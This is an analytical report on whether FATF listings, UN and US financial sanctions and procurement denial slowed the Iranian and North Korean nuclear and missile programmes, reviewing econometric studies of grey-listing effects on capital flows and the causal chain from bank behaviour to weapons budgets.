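# Did financial measures slow the Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes?

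## What are the financial measures, and how are they meant to slow a weapons programme?

Since 2006, when North Korea tested its first nuclear device, the United Nations Security Council has passed a series of resolutions against the nuclear and ballistic-missile programmes of North Korea and Iran. The dispute with Iran has centred on uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power reactors or material for bombs. Other governments have at different times negotiated with the two states, sabotaged their equipment, and used or threatened force. Throughout, they have also frozen accounts, cut Iranian and North Korean banks off from foreign ones, and threatened outsiders who keep doing business in either country. These financial measures are meant to bring the two governments to the negotiating table and to leave the weapons builders with less money and fewer ways to spend it.

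It is much harder to establish whether the measures achieved that second purpose than whether they caused economic harm. The answer now also matters to people who want to enforce agreements on artificial intelligence by controlling the supply of advanced chips, since they too would be relying on pressure in one area to produce restraint in another.

The financial measures that people tend to call "sanctions" fall into at least four layers, which come from different bodies and carry different legal force.

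### FATF listing and countermeasures

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that the G7 created in 1989. It has 38 member jurisdictions and two regional members, according to the British finance ministry's guidance to regulated firms, *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (HM Treasury, 2026). FATF writes standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Proliferation financing means raising, moving or providing money for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. FATF adopted its current standards, called the Recommendations, in February 2012 and has amended them many times since (FATF, 2012).

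FATF also publishes two lists of countries, which it revises three times a year. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) defines the grey list as countries that have committed to fix weaknesses in their financial controls within an agreed time. The black list holds countries with more serious failings. FATF calls for enhanced due diligence (closer checks on customers and payments) for every country on the black list, and in the worst cases it also calls for countermeasures, which restrict financial dealings with the country as a whole.

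Only North Korea and Iran are under FATF countermeasures. Myanmar, the third country on the black list, faces only enhanced due diligence. FATF has repeated its call on North Korea since 2011, and in *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) it again told states to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and limit dealings with North Korean persons. Most cross-border payments pass through correspondent relationships, which are the accounts that banks hold with one another, so a bank without them is of little use for foreign trade.

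FATF moved more slowly towards its current countermeasures against Iran. Iran committed to an action plan in June 2016, but most of the work was unfinished when the plan expired in January 2018. FATF called for some lighter supervisory steps in October 2019, then for full countermeasures from February 2020. The terms are still softer than North Korea's. The October 2025 edition of FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) specified only two measures, both about refusing branches and offices. By June 2026, FATF had added limits on business relationships and a ban on new correspondent accounts, though banks need only review existing ones. It had also extended all four measures to firms that handle virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies.

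FATF left its black list unchanged at its October 2026 plenary. It renewed its call for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, according to a US Treasury notice published in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported on 31 October that FATF acknowledged limited progress by Iran (a framework for receiving asset-freezing requests from abroad) but still found "fundamental deficiencies" in how the country criminalises terrorist financing and freezes terrorist assets.

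FATF cannot give banks orders. A listing gets its legal force from national law, which sometimes goes further than FATF asks. Under the British rules that HM Treasury described in February 2026, firms must apply enhanced due diligence to customers and transactions linked to a country on either list, although FATF does not ask for this in the case of grey-listed countries. Banks and investors may also withdraw from a listed country without being ordered to, which some writers call market enforcement. Iran and North Korea are poor cases for estimating how much money moves in this way because of a listing alone, since both are also under financial sanctions. Of the 25 countries on the two lists in February 2026, nine were under such sanctions, including all three on the black list.

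### UN targeted financial sanctions and Recommendation 7

Under targeted financial sanctions, the Security Council or one of its committees designates a person or organisation, and all UN members must then freeze that party's assets and stop anyone in their territory from making funds available to it. The Council first imposed these sanctions on both countries in 2006, through Resolution 1718 on North Korea and Resolution 1737 on Iran.

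The two regimes then diverged. The Council tightened the Iranian regime with three further resolutions by 2010, then ended all the Iran resolutions under the 2015 nuclear deal. They came back into force on 27 September 2025 through the deal's "snapback" procedure (FATF, *Re-application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*, 2025). The Council has only added to its measures against North Korea. *Understanding U.S. and International Sanctions on North Korea* (Wertz, 2020), a report for the non-governmental National Committee on North Korea, describes those sanctions as targeted up to 2015 and near-comprehensive from 2016. Under the later resolutions, UN members must bar all North Korean banks, including those the Council has not named, from holding correspondent accounts or running branches on their territory.

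FATF links this layer to its own in Recommendation 7, where it tells countries to carry out the UN's proliferation-related freezes "without delay" (wording reproduced by the Caribbean regional body, CFATF, in *Recommendation 7*). FATF's assessors then examine whether they do. Recommendation 7 concerns people and organisations that the UN has designated, whereas countermeasures concern a country's financial system.

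The FATF standard's narrow scope was a compromise, as Dall (2016) recounts in *Countering Proliferation Finance*. The Bush administration first wanted to put the subject under the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led scheme for intercepting illicit weapons cargoes. France objected that extra obligations would deter countries from joining, and the G7 settled on FATF instead. Obama's officials then pushed for a duty based on activity, requiring banks to watch for any transaction linked to nuclear or missile work, whoever the parties were. Germany led the opposition, arguing that banks could not exercise such "general vigilance" and that the burden would harm exporters. The standard FATF adopted in 2012 covered only parties on the UN lists.

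Dall was unimpressed with the recommendation. UN resolutions already bound every member state, so it created no new obligation, and most banks said they were already screening payments against the lists. When he wrote, the UN's North Korea list named 28 individuals and 32 entities, far fewer than were involved, and North Korea made heavy use of front companies that were on no list. The designation criteria do cover people who act for a listed party and firms that it owns or controls, but this helps only if a bank knows about the connection. In October 2020 FATF partly addressed this sort of criticism by requiring countries and financial firms to assess the risk that someone will breach or evade the freezes. The duty to freeze is still based on the list, so a government could meet it in good faith while much of the relevant money went through.

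### US secondary sanctions and exclusion from the dollar system

The American measures are the strongest because foreign banks process dollar payments through correspondent accounts at US banks. The US government can therefore threaten to cut off a bank in Frankfurt or Dubai from accounts it needs every day.

Secondary sanctions are penalties on foreign firms and banks that deal with a sanctioned country. According to Dall, the United States introduced them against Iran in 2010. Wertz wrote that legislation and an executive order introduced them against North Korea in 2016. A related power, section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, lets the US Treasury name a bank or jurisdiction as a "primary money laundering concern" and close US correspondent accounts to its business. The Treasury used it against Banco Delta Asia, a Macau bank with North Korean clients, in 2005, against Iran in 2011 and against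 North Korea in June 2016.

For a bank facing these powers, Iranian or North Korean business is worth little compared with access to dollars. The bank also can't reliably tell lawful customers from front companies, so it drops the business altogether. Dall reported fines of up to $8.9 billion on international banks that had moved Iran-linked payments through the US system, and thought many banks had come to heed American regulators more than their own governments. He also saw a drawback in that Washington had drifted from pursuing nuclear and missile transactions towards deterring trade with entire countries, and had given banks little guidance on how to spot proliferation financing.

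The FATF countermeasures add little for American banks, because US law already bars the banks from correspondent accounts that FATF only asks states to restrict. GRC Report's *FATF Shifts Risk Designations While High-Risk Jurisdictions Hold Steady* describes FATF's position as far narrower than the existing US prohibitions.

### Procurement denial

The fourth layer is procurement denial, which means stopping a programme from buying particular items, however much money it has. The UN resolutions of 2006 restricted trade in arms and in dual-use items, which are civilian goods that can also be used for weapons. For North Korea, the Council later added a catch-all clause covering anything that could contribute to the weapons programmes, a duty to inspect cargo, and a ban on all exports of machinery, metals and vehicles to the country.

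Dall argued for financial controls on the grounds that a buyer without funds it can move is unlikely to get sensitive technology. But recent evidence suggests that a state largely shut out of banking can keep buying. Rudaw summarised a Reuters investigation of October 2026 which found that at least $2 billion of military equipment had entered Iran since January 2025, and that the parties had settled 97 per cent of the transactions Reuters reviewed "without currency transfer". That share covers only the deals Reuters could examine, and the purchases were of military equipment in general, so it does not measure nuclear procurement.

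The Security Council's bans on North Korean exports do not fit neatly into any of the four layers. In 2016 and 2017, the Council banned most of the country's exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. These bans reduce national income directly, without banks having to change their behaviour. Any estimate of how much financial measures reduced North Korean income after 2016 therefore has to exclude the effect of the bans.

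### From a listing to a slower programme

For a financial measure to slow a weapons programme by starving it, five things have to happen in order:

1. A government or international body adopts the measure and puts it into force.

2. Banks respond by closing accounts, refusing payments or charging more for the risk.

3. The country earns less, because it sells less abroad or loses more of each sale to middlemen and delay.

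4. The weapons programme has a smaller budget, or can't complete purchases it would otherwise have made.

5. The programme reaches its technical goals later than it would have done.

The fourth step has two halves because financial measures can lead to it in two ways. They can reduce national income and, with it, the state budget, which requires broad pressure on the economy. They can also block the payment for a particular purchase, which can stop it even when the government has plenty of money. Blocking payments requires accurate information about a few buyers, and in principle it could work with hardly any effect on the wider population.

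Most of the available evidence concerns a single step, and there are specific reasons not to treat it as evidence for the next step.

Adopting a measure does not guarantee that banks or traders obey it. Wertz noted that UN members differ a good deal in their will and technical capacity to enforce the North Korean sanctions. When the Security Council first banned North Korean coal exports in March 2016, it made an exemption for "livelihoods", and Chinese imports of North Korean coal rose that year. FATF has conceded that North Korea's connections to the international financial system have increased despite its repeated calls, though it has not said by how much.

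Even if banks change their behaviour, the country's income may not fall. According to Wertz, the targeted sanctions of 2005 to 2015 impeded some North Korean arms sales and complicated the country's access to banks, but the economy still grew modestly, helped by greater tolerance of markets at home and by trade with China. That trade also made it easier for North Korea to evade financial sanctions and to buy goods for its weapons programmes. So the second step, a change in bank behaviour, happened at least in part, but the third, a loss of income, either did not happen or was hidden by something larger.

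How a loss of income affects the weapons budget depends on a political decision. A government that ranks its nuclear programme above nearly everything else can hold that budget steady and let the cuts fall on households, roads or the conventional army. It may even spend more on weapons if it takes the pressure as proof that it needs them. People probably misjudge this step most, because they can see a currency collapse but not a secret weapons budget.

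A smaller budget also slows a programme only if money is what limits its speed. If the limit is trained engineers, a design problem or one component that is hard to obtain, losing some of the budget may make no difference. Where a single component is the limit, blocking access to it could stop work for years.

Some invented numbers show how quickly an effect can fade along the income route. Suppose a measure cuts a country's foreign payments by 30 per cent. Suppose each 1 per cent lost in payments costs 0.2 per cent of national income, each 1 per cent of income costs the weapons programme 0.3 per cent of its budget, and each 1 per cent of budget costs 0.5 per cent of its speed. Then

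$$30\% \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.9\%$$

In this calculation, a severe banking shock slows the programme by only 0.9 per cent. Nobody knows the real ratios, and the third could be negative. The calculation also assumes that everything responds smoothly, which would not be true of a programme waiting on a single part. Still, good evidence for the 30 per cent figure would be almost no help in establishing the 0.9 per cent figure.

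### What counts as pace

For Iran, analysts usually measure the last step by uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Analysts therefore also consider the size of the stockpile and the capacity of the enrichment machines, and often combine these with the enrichment level to estimate a "breakout time", the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This estimate excludes the work of building the bomb and a missile to carry it. North Korea has also produced plutonium, another bomb material, from spent reactor fuel, and outsiders more often judge its progress by its nuclear and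 missile tests.

### Five possible results

Whether financial measures worked depends on which result one hoped for. The weakest is higher cost, where the government pays more to reach the same capability on the same date. With delay, the capability arrives later. A ceiling means that the programme stalls below some level for as long as the measure lasts, for instance because it cannot get a part it needs. A negotiated limit is a decision by the government to stop short of what it could do, in return for relief or some other benefit. Abandonment means giving up the weapons effort altogether, which the Security Council formally demands of North Korea.

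Cost, delay and ceilings result from constraints on a programme, whereas limits and abandonment are choices its leadership makes. A leadership can choose to bargain because sanctions are hurting the wider economy, even if they have never reduced the weapons budget. Pressure could therefore produce a negotiated limit without first delaying the programme. If a weapons budget held up under sanctions, that is evidence against a delay caused by lost income, but it is weak evidence about whether sanctions influenced bargaining.

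Bargaining works only if someone can credibly lift the pressure in exchange for the concession. FATF's black list is poorly suited to this because FATF says Iran will stay on it until it has completed its full action plan, and uranium enrichment is not one of the items. The six outstanding items concern matters such as terrorist financing, customer checks, unlicensed money transmitters and the information attached to wire transfers. Iran could halt enrichment and remain listed. It could also, on paper, finish the plan with its centrifuges still running, although FATF does cite proliferation risk among its reasons for the countermeasures. UN and US sanctions are easier to trade for nuclear concessions because the nuclear programme is among their stated grounds.

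### Compared with what?

The delay caused by a measure is the time between when a programme would have reached some capability without it and when the programme actually did. Nobody can observe the first date, so every claim that sanctions slowed a programme, or failed to, rests on a guess about it. A programme that advanced every year under sanctions may still have advanced more slowly than it would have without them.

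The usual way to estimate the effect of such measures is to compare cases, but here there are only two countries, with very different economies. The Security Council also passed its main North Korean resolutions in response to nuclear and missile tests, so sanctions increased in the years when the programme was advancing. Someone who took that correlation at face value would conclude that sanctions speed programmes up. In the first half of 2016 alone, North Korea came under a new US sanctions law, a much tougher UN resolution and a section 311 designation, when FATF countermeasures had already been in place for five years. No statistical method can separate the effects of measures that overlap like this with one country and a handful of observations. The evidence may be getting worse, too, as FATF has complained that the end of the UN expert panel on North Korea makes reliable information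 on proliferation financing harder to obtain.

A weapons programme can slow for reasons other than sanctions, such as sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the year US secondary sanctions began, so a chart of Iranian enrichment alone does not show which of the two caused a slowdown.

Plain technical failure is another. On 28 April 2016 North Korea launched what appeared to be two intermediate-range missiles and both failed soon after lift-off, by the South Korean defence ministry's account. That was eight weeks after the tougher UN resolution. It would be odd to credit the resolution with a failure so soon, but a table that simply set sanctions beside test results year by year would invite exactly that reading. (The attribution can also go wrong in the other direction, because a missile may fail on account of a poor substitute for a part that export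 controls had put out of reach.)

Diplomacy also makes the effect of sanctions harder to isolate. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea was to roll back its nuclear programme, and the United States loosened its trade restrictions in 1995 and again in 2000, so restraint in those years coincided with lighter sanctions. However, the United States had threatened to seek UN sanctions during the crisis that led to the deal, and one can argue that the threat helped bring it about. When pressure contributes to an agreement that then limits the programme, it may not be possible to say clearly which of them caused the slowdown.

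Finally, a government's own decisions may slow its programme. North Korea closed its borders against Covid-19 in 2020, and the economic damage is hard to separate from that of the sanctions. It had also rushed in 2016 and 2017 to reach what it called the "completion" of its nuclear arsenal, so less activity at its test site afterwards could mean either that money had run short or that the government had what it wanted for the moment.

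## Does a FATF listing reduce the money flowing into a country?

Studies of whether banks respond to FATF have mostly used the grey list, because dozens of countries have joined and left it, while only two have faced countermeasures since 2010. FATF does not ask anyone to stop paying or lending to a grey-listed country, so if a listing reduces the money flowing in, it is because banks and investors chose to pull back, which is known as market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) set out the argument that later studies have tested. A credible international body publishes information about the risk of dealing with a country, banks and investors restrict that country's access to capital, and its government changes its laws to regain that access. She expected this to work where countries compete for capital.

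A bank may stop serving a foreign customer or partner bank it does not suspect, because the fees it earns may not cover the cost of checks and the risk of a fine. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank that put the added cost of enhanced due diligence at £7,000 to £20,000 for a correspondent account that normally cost no more than £2,400 to maintain. With added costs that high, it makes sense for a bank to close a small account that brings in little in fees.

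The five main studies disagree about whether a FATF listing reduces inflows enough to matter to a country. Their estimates range from no detectable effect to a fall in capital inflows worth 7.6 per cent of GDP.

### Payments and bank balances

Collin and his co-authors used monthly counts of customer payments from SWIFT, the main network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The data covered 225 countries and territories from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared each country's payments while it was on FATF's lists with its payments at other times, after removing changes shared by all countries. Countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments while listed, but the number they sent did not change consistently.

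Collin and colleagues had not expected this asymmetry. In a plan registered before the analysis, they predicted that payments would fall in both directions, as they should if banks were closing correspondent accounts. They also predicted a larger fall in payments from places with strict regulators, where banks have most to fear. Instead, the decline was more likely in payments from countries with weak controls. Their results therefore support the view that a listing has some effect, but they don't support the usual explanation for it. They found only limited evidence that the effect reached trade. They also counted payment messages rather than the amount of money sent, so a bank that combined ten payments into one would appear in their data as a loss of nine payments.

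Morse used quarterly figures for 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, the sums that banks owe to counterparties in other countries, and found that they were about 15 to 16 per cent lower for countries on the FATF list. This was the best statistical evidence for market enforcement, but it came from only ten of the 47 countries that FATF listed in the period. Her regression also used figures on inflation, public debt, credit and several other variables, and it excluded every country-quarter in which any of these was missing.

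Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, put the missing countries back, and the effect disappeared. In the version published in 2024, they first reproduced Morse's result on her 656 observations. They then removed all the control variables and reran the regression on the same observations, and the estimate hardly moved (from −0.157 to −0.148 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a 14 per cent fall in both cases). Because the controls made so little difference, they could leave them out and add the countries that lacked data on them. With 2,680 observations, the fall shrank to under 3 per cent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Filling in the missing controls with estimated values gave a small increase, also indistinguishable from zero.

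Case-Ruchala and Nance also objected to the type of regression. Countries join the list at different times, and the standard method partly compares newly listed countries with those already listed. If the effect of a listing grows or fades with time, that comparison can bias the estimate. They switched to a newer method that compares each batch of newly listed countries with countries that FATF never listed, and extended the data to 2020. They again found no significant effect on bank liabilities, and none on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

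This shows that Morse's figure depended heavily on which ten countries had complete data. It is much weaker evidence that listings do nothing. With the newer method, the 95 per cent confidence interval for quarterly bank liabilities runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, so Morse's estimate is well within it. The simpler regression on 2,680 observations is more informative because it rules out a fall of much more than 6 per cent, but it has the faults that led them to change methods. They also warn that the batches of newly listed countries are small.

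### Capital flows and the problem of what else was happening

FATF put Greece on the grey list in February 2010, as the Greek debt crisis was breaking. The crisis gave investors a much stronger reason to leave than the country's money-laundering rules did. More than twenty other listings date from the same month, so anything else that hit weak economies in early 2010 could be mistaken for an effect of listing. A researcher has to control for such factors, and there are hundreds of them to choose from. If she picks a few by judgement, she may miss the one that matters, or keep trying combinations until one gives a striking result.

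Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, left the choice to a technique called lasso. They assembled quarterly data on 89 economies, nearly all emerging or developing, from 2000 to 2017. From 37 basic variables, such as exchange rates, reserves, credit ratings and US interest rates, they generated 2,842 possible controls. Lasso picks the coefficients $\beta$ that make this sum as small as possible:

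$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(y_i - x_i'\beta\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the capital flow and $x_i$ is the list of controls. The first part measures how badly the controls predict the flow, as in an ordinary regression. The second part adds a penalty for every coefficient that differs from zero, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If a control improves the prediction too little to offset its penalty, its coefficient becomes zero and the control drops out.

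Lasso on its own may drop a variable that predicts capital flows weakly but listing strongly, which would bias the result. Kida and Paetzold therefore ran it twice, once to predict flows and once to predict listing, and then ran an ordinary regression with every control selected in either round.

The study estimated that a FATF listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP. When estimated separately, direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP. Missing data reduced the sample to 81 economies, 28 of which FATF had listed at some point.

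This estimate may be too high. Lasso can select controls only from the variables it is given, and Kida and Paetzold lagged all the domestic ones by a year. Those controls would miss a crisis that began in the same quarter as the listing, as happened in Greece, which is in some of their regressions. The estimate also grew from 4.8 per cent to 8.2 per cent when they counted four quarters on each side of the listing as affected instead of one. Their charts show a sharp dip around the listing and a quick rebound, so averaging over more quarters should have made the estimate smaller. They acknowledge that the wider windows may be picking up other influences.

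The newest study found smaller effects. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, assembled data on 86 countries between 2000 and 2024, including 45 that FATF had grey-listed. They used lasso too, then checked it with double machine learning, which doesn't assume that a handful of controls can capture everything that matters. One algorithm predicts a country's capital flows from all the controls. Another predicts whether the country is close to a listing date. What remains after subtracting the predictions is the part of each that the controls can't explain, and the estimated effect comes from how the two remainders move together:

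$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\sum \tilde{z}\,\tilde{y}}{\sum \tilde{z}^2}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the unexplained part of the flows and $\tilde{z}$ is the unexplained part of the listing. The algorithms make each country's predictions after training on other countries only, so they can't simply memorise its history.

The estimated fall in bank and capital inflows ranges from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP across the two methods. In the lasso results, the fall in bank inflows was not statistically significant with only country and quarter fixed effects as controls, but became significant when Lagarda and Verastegui added US interest rates. It is unclear why this made a difference, because US interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the quarter effects should already have fully absorbed them.

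Lagarda and Verastegui's third method, regression discontinuity in time, depends less on controls. It compares a country with itself just before and just after FATF publishes the list. They fitted one line to the flows in the four quarters before publication and another to the flows from publication onwards, then measured the gap between the two lines at publication. Bank inflows dropped by about 1.25 per cent of quarterly GDP, and capital inflows by about 1.4 per cent. They then randomly reassigned the listings 500 times to other quarters in which FATF had issued statements, and these false dates produced gaps close to zero.

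This is the most persuasive evidence in the literature that listings have an effect. A country's slow decline would not produce a sudden gap in the quarter of its listing. A crisis that began in that quarter could, because the method can't date changes more precisely than to the quarter. But inflows also jumped when countries left the list, which badly timed crises would not explain. Inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the initial loss. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the shortfall to the cost of rebuilding correspondent relationships that banks had ended.

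### Why the answers differ

The missing countries explain most of the gap between Morse's results and those of Case-Ruchala and Nance, and the choice of controls explains part of the gap between the two studies that used lasso. The studies also differ in two ways related to time.

Banks can anticipate a FATF listing because evaluations are slow and news of them leaks. At least 27 weeks pass between the assessors' visit and the discussion of their report, and the country may then get a year to fix its problems before FATF lists it. If banks withdraw early, a study that compares flows before and after the listing starts from a level that has already fallen, and so understates the fall. For this reason, Kida and Paetzold counted the quarters just before a listing as part of the event, and they saw capital leaving a few quarters ahead of the announcement. Lagarda and Verastegui found a larger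 drop in bank inflows when they dated the event from the first public announcement (1.55 per cent) than from the listing itself (1.25 per cent). Collin and colleagues, however, saw no significant fall in payments before a listing, and thought that the effect arrived late. Investors may act in advance while payment departments wait for the official notice, but nobody has tested that.

The other difference is the frequency of the data. Annual figures may not show a dip in inflows that lasts only two quarters. Case-Ruchala and Nance had quarterly data on bank liabilities but used annual data in their final tests of investment and aid, so those tests could have missed a short dip. The two lasso studies measured flows, but Case-Ruchala and Nance measured bank liabilities as a stock, the total outstanding at a given date, and one quarter of weak inflows changes a large total only slightly.

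To compare the results in dollars, suppose a country has a quarterly GDP of $25 billion and that the relevant stock of cross-border bank liabilities is $10 billion.

| Study | Estimated change | In the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | 7–10% fewer payments received | No dollar figure without payment values |
| Morse | Bank liabilities 15–16% lower | $1.5–1.6 billion off the stock |
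| Case-Ruchala and Nance, simple regression on the fuller sample | Bank liabilities under 3% lower, not significant | Under $300 million off the stock, possibly nothing |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP (4.8% with the narrowest window) | $1.9 billion a quarter ($1.2 billion) |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, lasso and double machine learning | Bank and capital inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP | $325–650 million a quarter |
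| Lagarda and Verastegui, drop on publication | Capital inflows lower by 1.4% of quarterly GDP | About $350 million a quarter |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, rise on delisting | Capital inflows higher by about 0.9% of quarterly GDP | About $215 million a quarter |

People often quote Kida and Paetzold's 7.6 per cent as if it referred to a year's GDP. In this country that would be $7.6 billion, four times the quarterly amount they estimated. Lagarda and Verastegui's own conversion to annual terms, which gives larger economies more weight, is a loss of about 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of annual GDP for bank inflows and about the same for capital inflows. For the invented country that means $600 million to $800 million a year. (The two measures overlap, so adding them together would probably count some of the money twice.)

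The newest positive result and the null result are fairly close in dollar terms. For a country with a hypothetical $10 billion stock, a loss of $325 million to $650 million in one quarter is 3 to 6.5 per cent, which is about the largest fall consistent with Case-Ruchala and Nance's simpler regression. Both results could therefore be roughly right, although the comparison would look different for a country with a smaller stock. On the present evidence, a grey-listing most plausibly reduces recorded inflows by one or two per cent of quarterly GDP for some quarters, with part of the loss persisting after the country leaves the list. Zero effect is still possible, and Kida and Paetzold's figure looks like an overestimate.

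### Do banks act on the lists?

Governments work hard to avoid a listing, which is odd if the loss is small or absent. They hire consultants to prepare for FATF's reviews, and some have rushed laws through parliament days before a FATF meeting. Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this with the "rational myth", a concept from the sociology of organisations. Organisations adopt a procedure because it looks technical and objective, everyone assumes it works, and few people check. On this account, governments comply because they believe markets will punish them, and their compliance strengthens that belief.

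To find out why a listing might not reduce the money flowing into a country, the researchers interviewed a small number of people, mainly at companies that help banks vet their customers. Three points came up repeatedly. Banks screen against dozens or even hundreds of lists, from the United Nations, the European Union, national treasuries and others, and these lists often conflict. Banks can also buy detailed files on individual customers, which are more precise than a label for a whole country. Staff at the vetting companies said that their software gave FATF's lists no special weight. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a 107-question questionnaire for assessing correspondent banks. It mentions FATF in nine questions but never refers to the lists.

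In a field experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman approached firms while posing as customers who wanted anonymous companies. Mentioning FATF's rules had no significant effect on whether the firms followed them. This is suggestive, but most of the firms were company-formation businesses, not banks.

In Lagarda and Verastegui's account, by contrast, many banks sort countries into risk categories inside automated compliance systems and update the categories when FATF publishes its lists. Payments that used to go straight through then wait for a manual check. The two accounts can't both describe the typical bank. Lagarda and Verastegui infer theirs largely from the timing of the flows, while Case-Ruchala and Nance rely on a few interviews in the United States and other rich countries. Records of what a few large banks did to their accounts in the weeks after a listing would be better evidence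 than another regression on national data, but banks keep such records private.

The differences between countries fit the market enforcement explanation fairly well. Lagarda and Verastegui found that bank inflows fell by 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 0.9 per cent in advanced ones. The falls were larger in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, where foreign banks matter most. However, Collin and his co-authors found that strict regulation elsewhere did not deepen the fall in payments, which counts against this explanation.

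Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. Case-Ruchala and Nance did not dispute this, and the result does not depend on who is right about banks. Fear of losing money may be enough to make a state change its laws, even when little money leaves. But depriving a weapons programme of funds requires an actual loss.

### Less crime, or just less money?

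None of these studies measured crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say their data can't separate lawful payments from illicit ones, but they infer from the size of the fall that a good part of it must have been in lawful business. The studies also couldn't track money that moved to cash couriers, informal transfer networks or stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar). Kida and Paetzold looked for such a shift in the "errors and omissions" line of the balance of payments, where untracked money tends to appear. That line rose slightly after a listing, but by much less than recorded inflows fell. This suggests most of the loss was real, at least for ordinary grey-listed countries.

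Counting criminal cases would not settle the question either. A country that tightens its controls should catch more launderers, so a rise in reports and convictions could mean better detection, more crime or both. A fall could mean that criminals had been deterred or had found other ways to move money. The ambiguity is worse for proliferation financing because a particular purchase may require a tiny sum compared with a country's total flows, so a grey-listing could reduce inflows by $500 million without affecting any payment for a weapons programme.

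### What the results mean for Iran and North Korea

Most of these estimates describe other countries. Neither Iran nor North Korea is in Kida and Paetzold's sample. Case-Ruchala and Nance left both out of their main analysis and reported that including them made no significant difference. Morse's data requirements left ten listed countries, and North Korea publishes too few economic statistics to have been one of them. Iran may have been, but the average would still mostly describe the other nine.

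Lagarda and Verastegui's table of listed countries includes Iran, along with a "Korea" that FATF listed in February 2010 and never removed, which is presumably the North. Their estimates cover only the 45 listed countries with enough data, and North Korea is very unlikely to be one of them. If Iran is included, it fits poorly with the others, because Lagarda and Verastegui date its listing to June 2016, when Iran agreed its action plan and FATF suspended the countermeasures then in force. That was a partial reprieve for Iran, whereas the other countries in the data were coming under new suspicion on their listing dates.

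Only Collin and colleagues estimated an effect for Iran and North Korea specifically. They split FATF's listings into three levels of severity, and these two countries are the only ones in the top level, countermeasures. In the simplest regression, payments received by the two countries fell by about 87 per cent. When the regression allowed each country its own long-run trend, the fall was 33 to 37 per cent. Payments sent, which had not fallen for other listed countries, fell by about 70 per cent in the simplest regression and by a little over a quarter in the one with country trends.

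These falls are much larger than the 7 to 10 per cent for listed countries in general, but they do not measure FATF's effect because, as the three researchers point out, countermeasures usually arrive together with sanctions. In March 2012, midway through their data, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions, which would have removed payments from the count whatever FATF had done. The gap between 87 and 33 per cent also shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about the two countries' existing trends. The reported margins of error are small, but the formulas behind them are unreliable when only two countries are affected.

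The grey-list figures also cannot be applied directly to Iran or North Korea, because a country that has already lost most of its banking links has less to lose. Suppose sanctions have cut the invented country's receipts through foreign banks from $5 billion a quarter to $500 million. A listing that deters a tenth of the remaining business would cost it $50 million a quarter, compared with $500 million before sanctions. The true proportion could be smaller than a tenth, because the banks that still deal with a heavily sanctioned country are those least deterred by official disapproval.

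The effect of a listing also depends on the kind of money a country receives. Much of the fall that Kida and Paetzold estimated was in direct and portfolio investment. Iran and North Korea receive little of either and depend far more on export income. North Korea also does not meet Morse's condition that countries compete for capital, because its government has never organised its economy around attracting foreign investors.

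These points suggest that a listing adds little to sanctions. But countermeasures go further than a grey-listing and apply to banks in countries that have no sanctions of their own, so their effect could be larger than the grey-list estimates. A listing might also matter more when sanctions are lifted. A European bank that was free to return to Iran in 2016 could still have stayed away because of FATF's warnings.

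The effect of FATF's listing on money flowing into Iran is very hard to isolate because FATF's decisions came close to other economic changes. When FATF suspended countermeasures in June 2016, Iran had just gained broad sanctions relief under the nuclear deal, though many American restrictions remained. When FATF called for full countermeasures again in February 2020, the United States had already reimposed its sanctions, and within weeks the pandemic and a collapse in oil prices also reduced Iran's income.

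## What have sanctions cost Iran, and did the loss reach its weapons budget?

Economists have made more progress in estimating what all the sanctions together cost Iran than in isolating FATF's part, though even the total is hard to measure. The United States first imposed sanctions during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, just after the revolution and shortly before an eight-year war with Iraq, so Iran has no normal, sanction-free years to serve as a baseline. Researchers have instead tracked how severe the sanctions were in each quarter or compared Iran with a combination of other countries.

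### Counting newspaper articles

Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, measured the severity of sanctions on Iran by counting articles about them in four American and two British daily newspapers. They averaged the counts across papers and days to reduce the influence of any one newsroom's habits. They counted articles about imposing sanctions separately from articles about lifting them, and scaled each series to run from 0 to 1. They then estimated a weight of 0.4 for the "lifting" series from the data and subtracted the weighted series from the "imposing" series.

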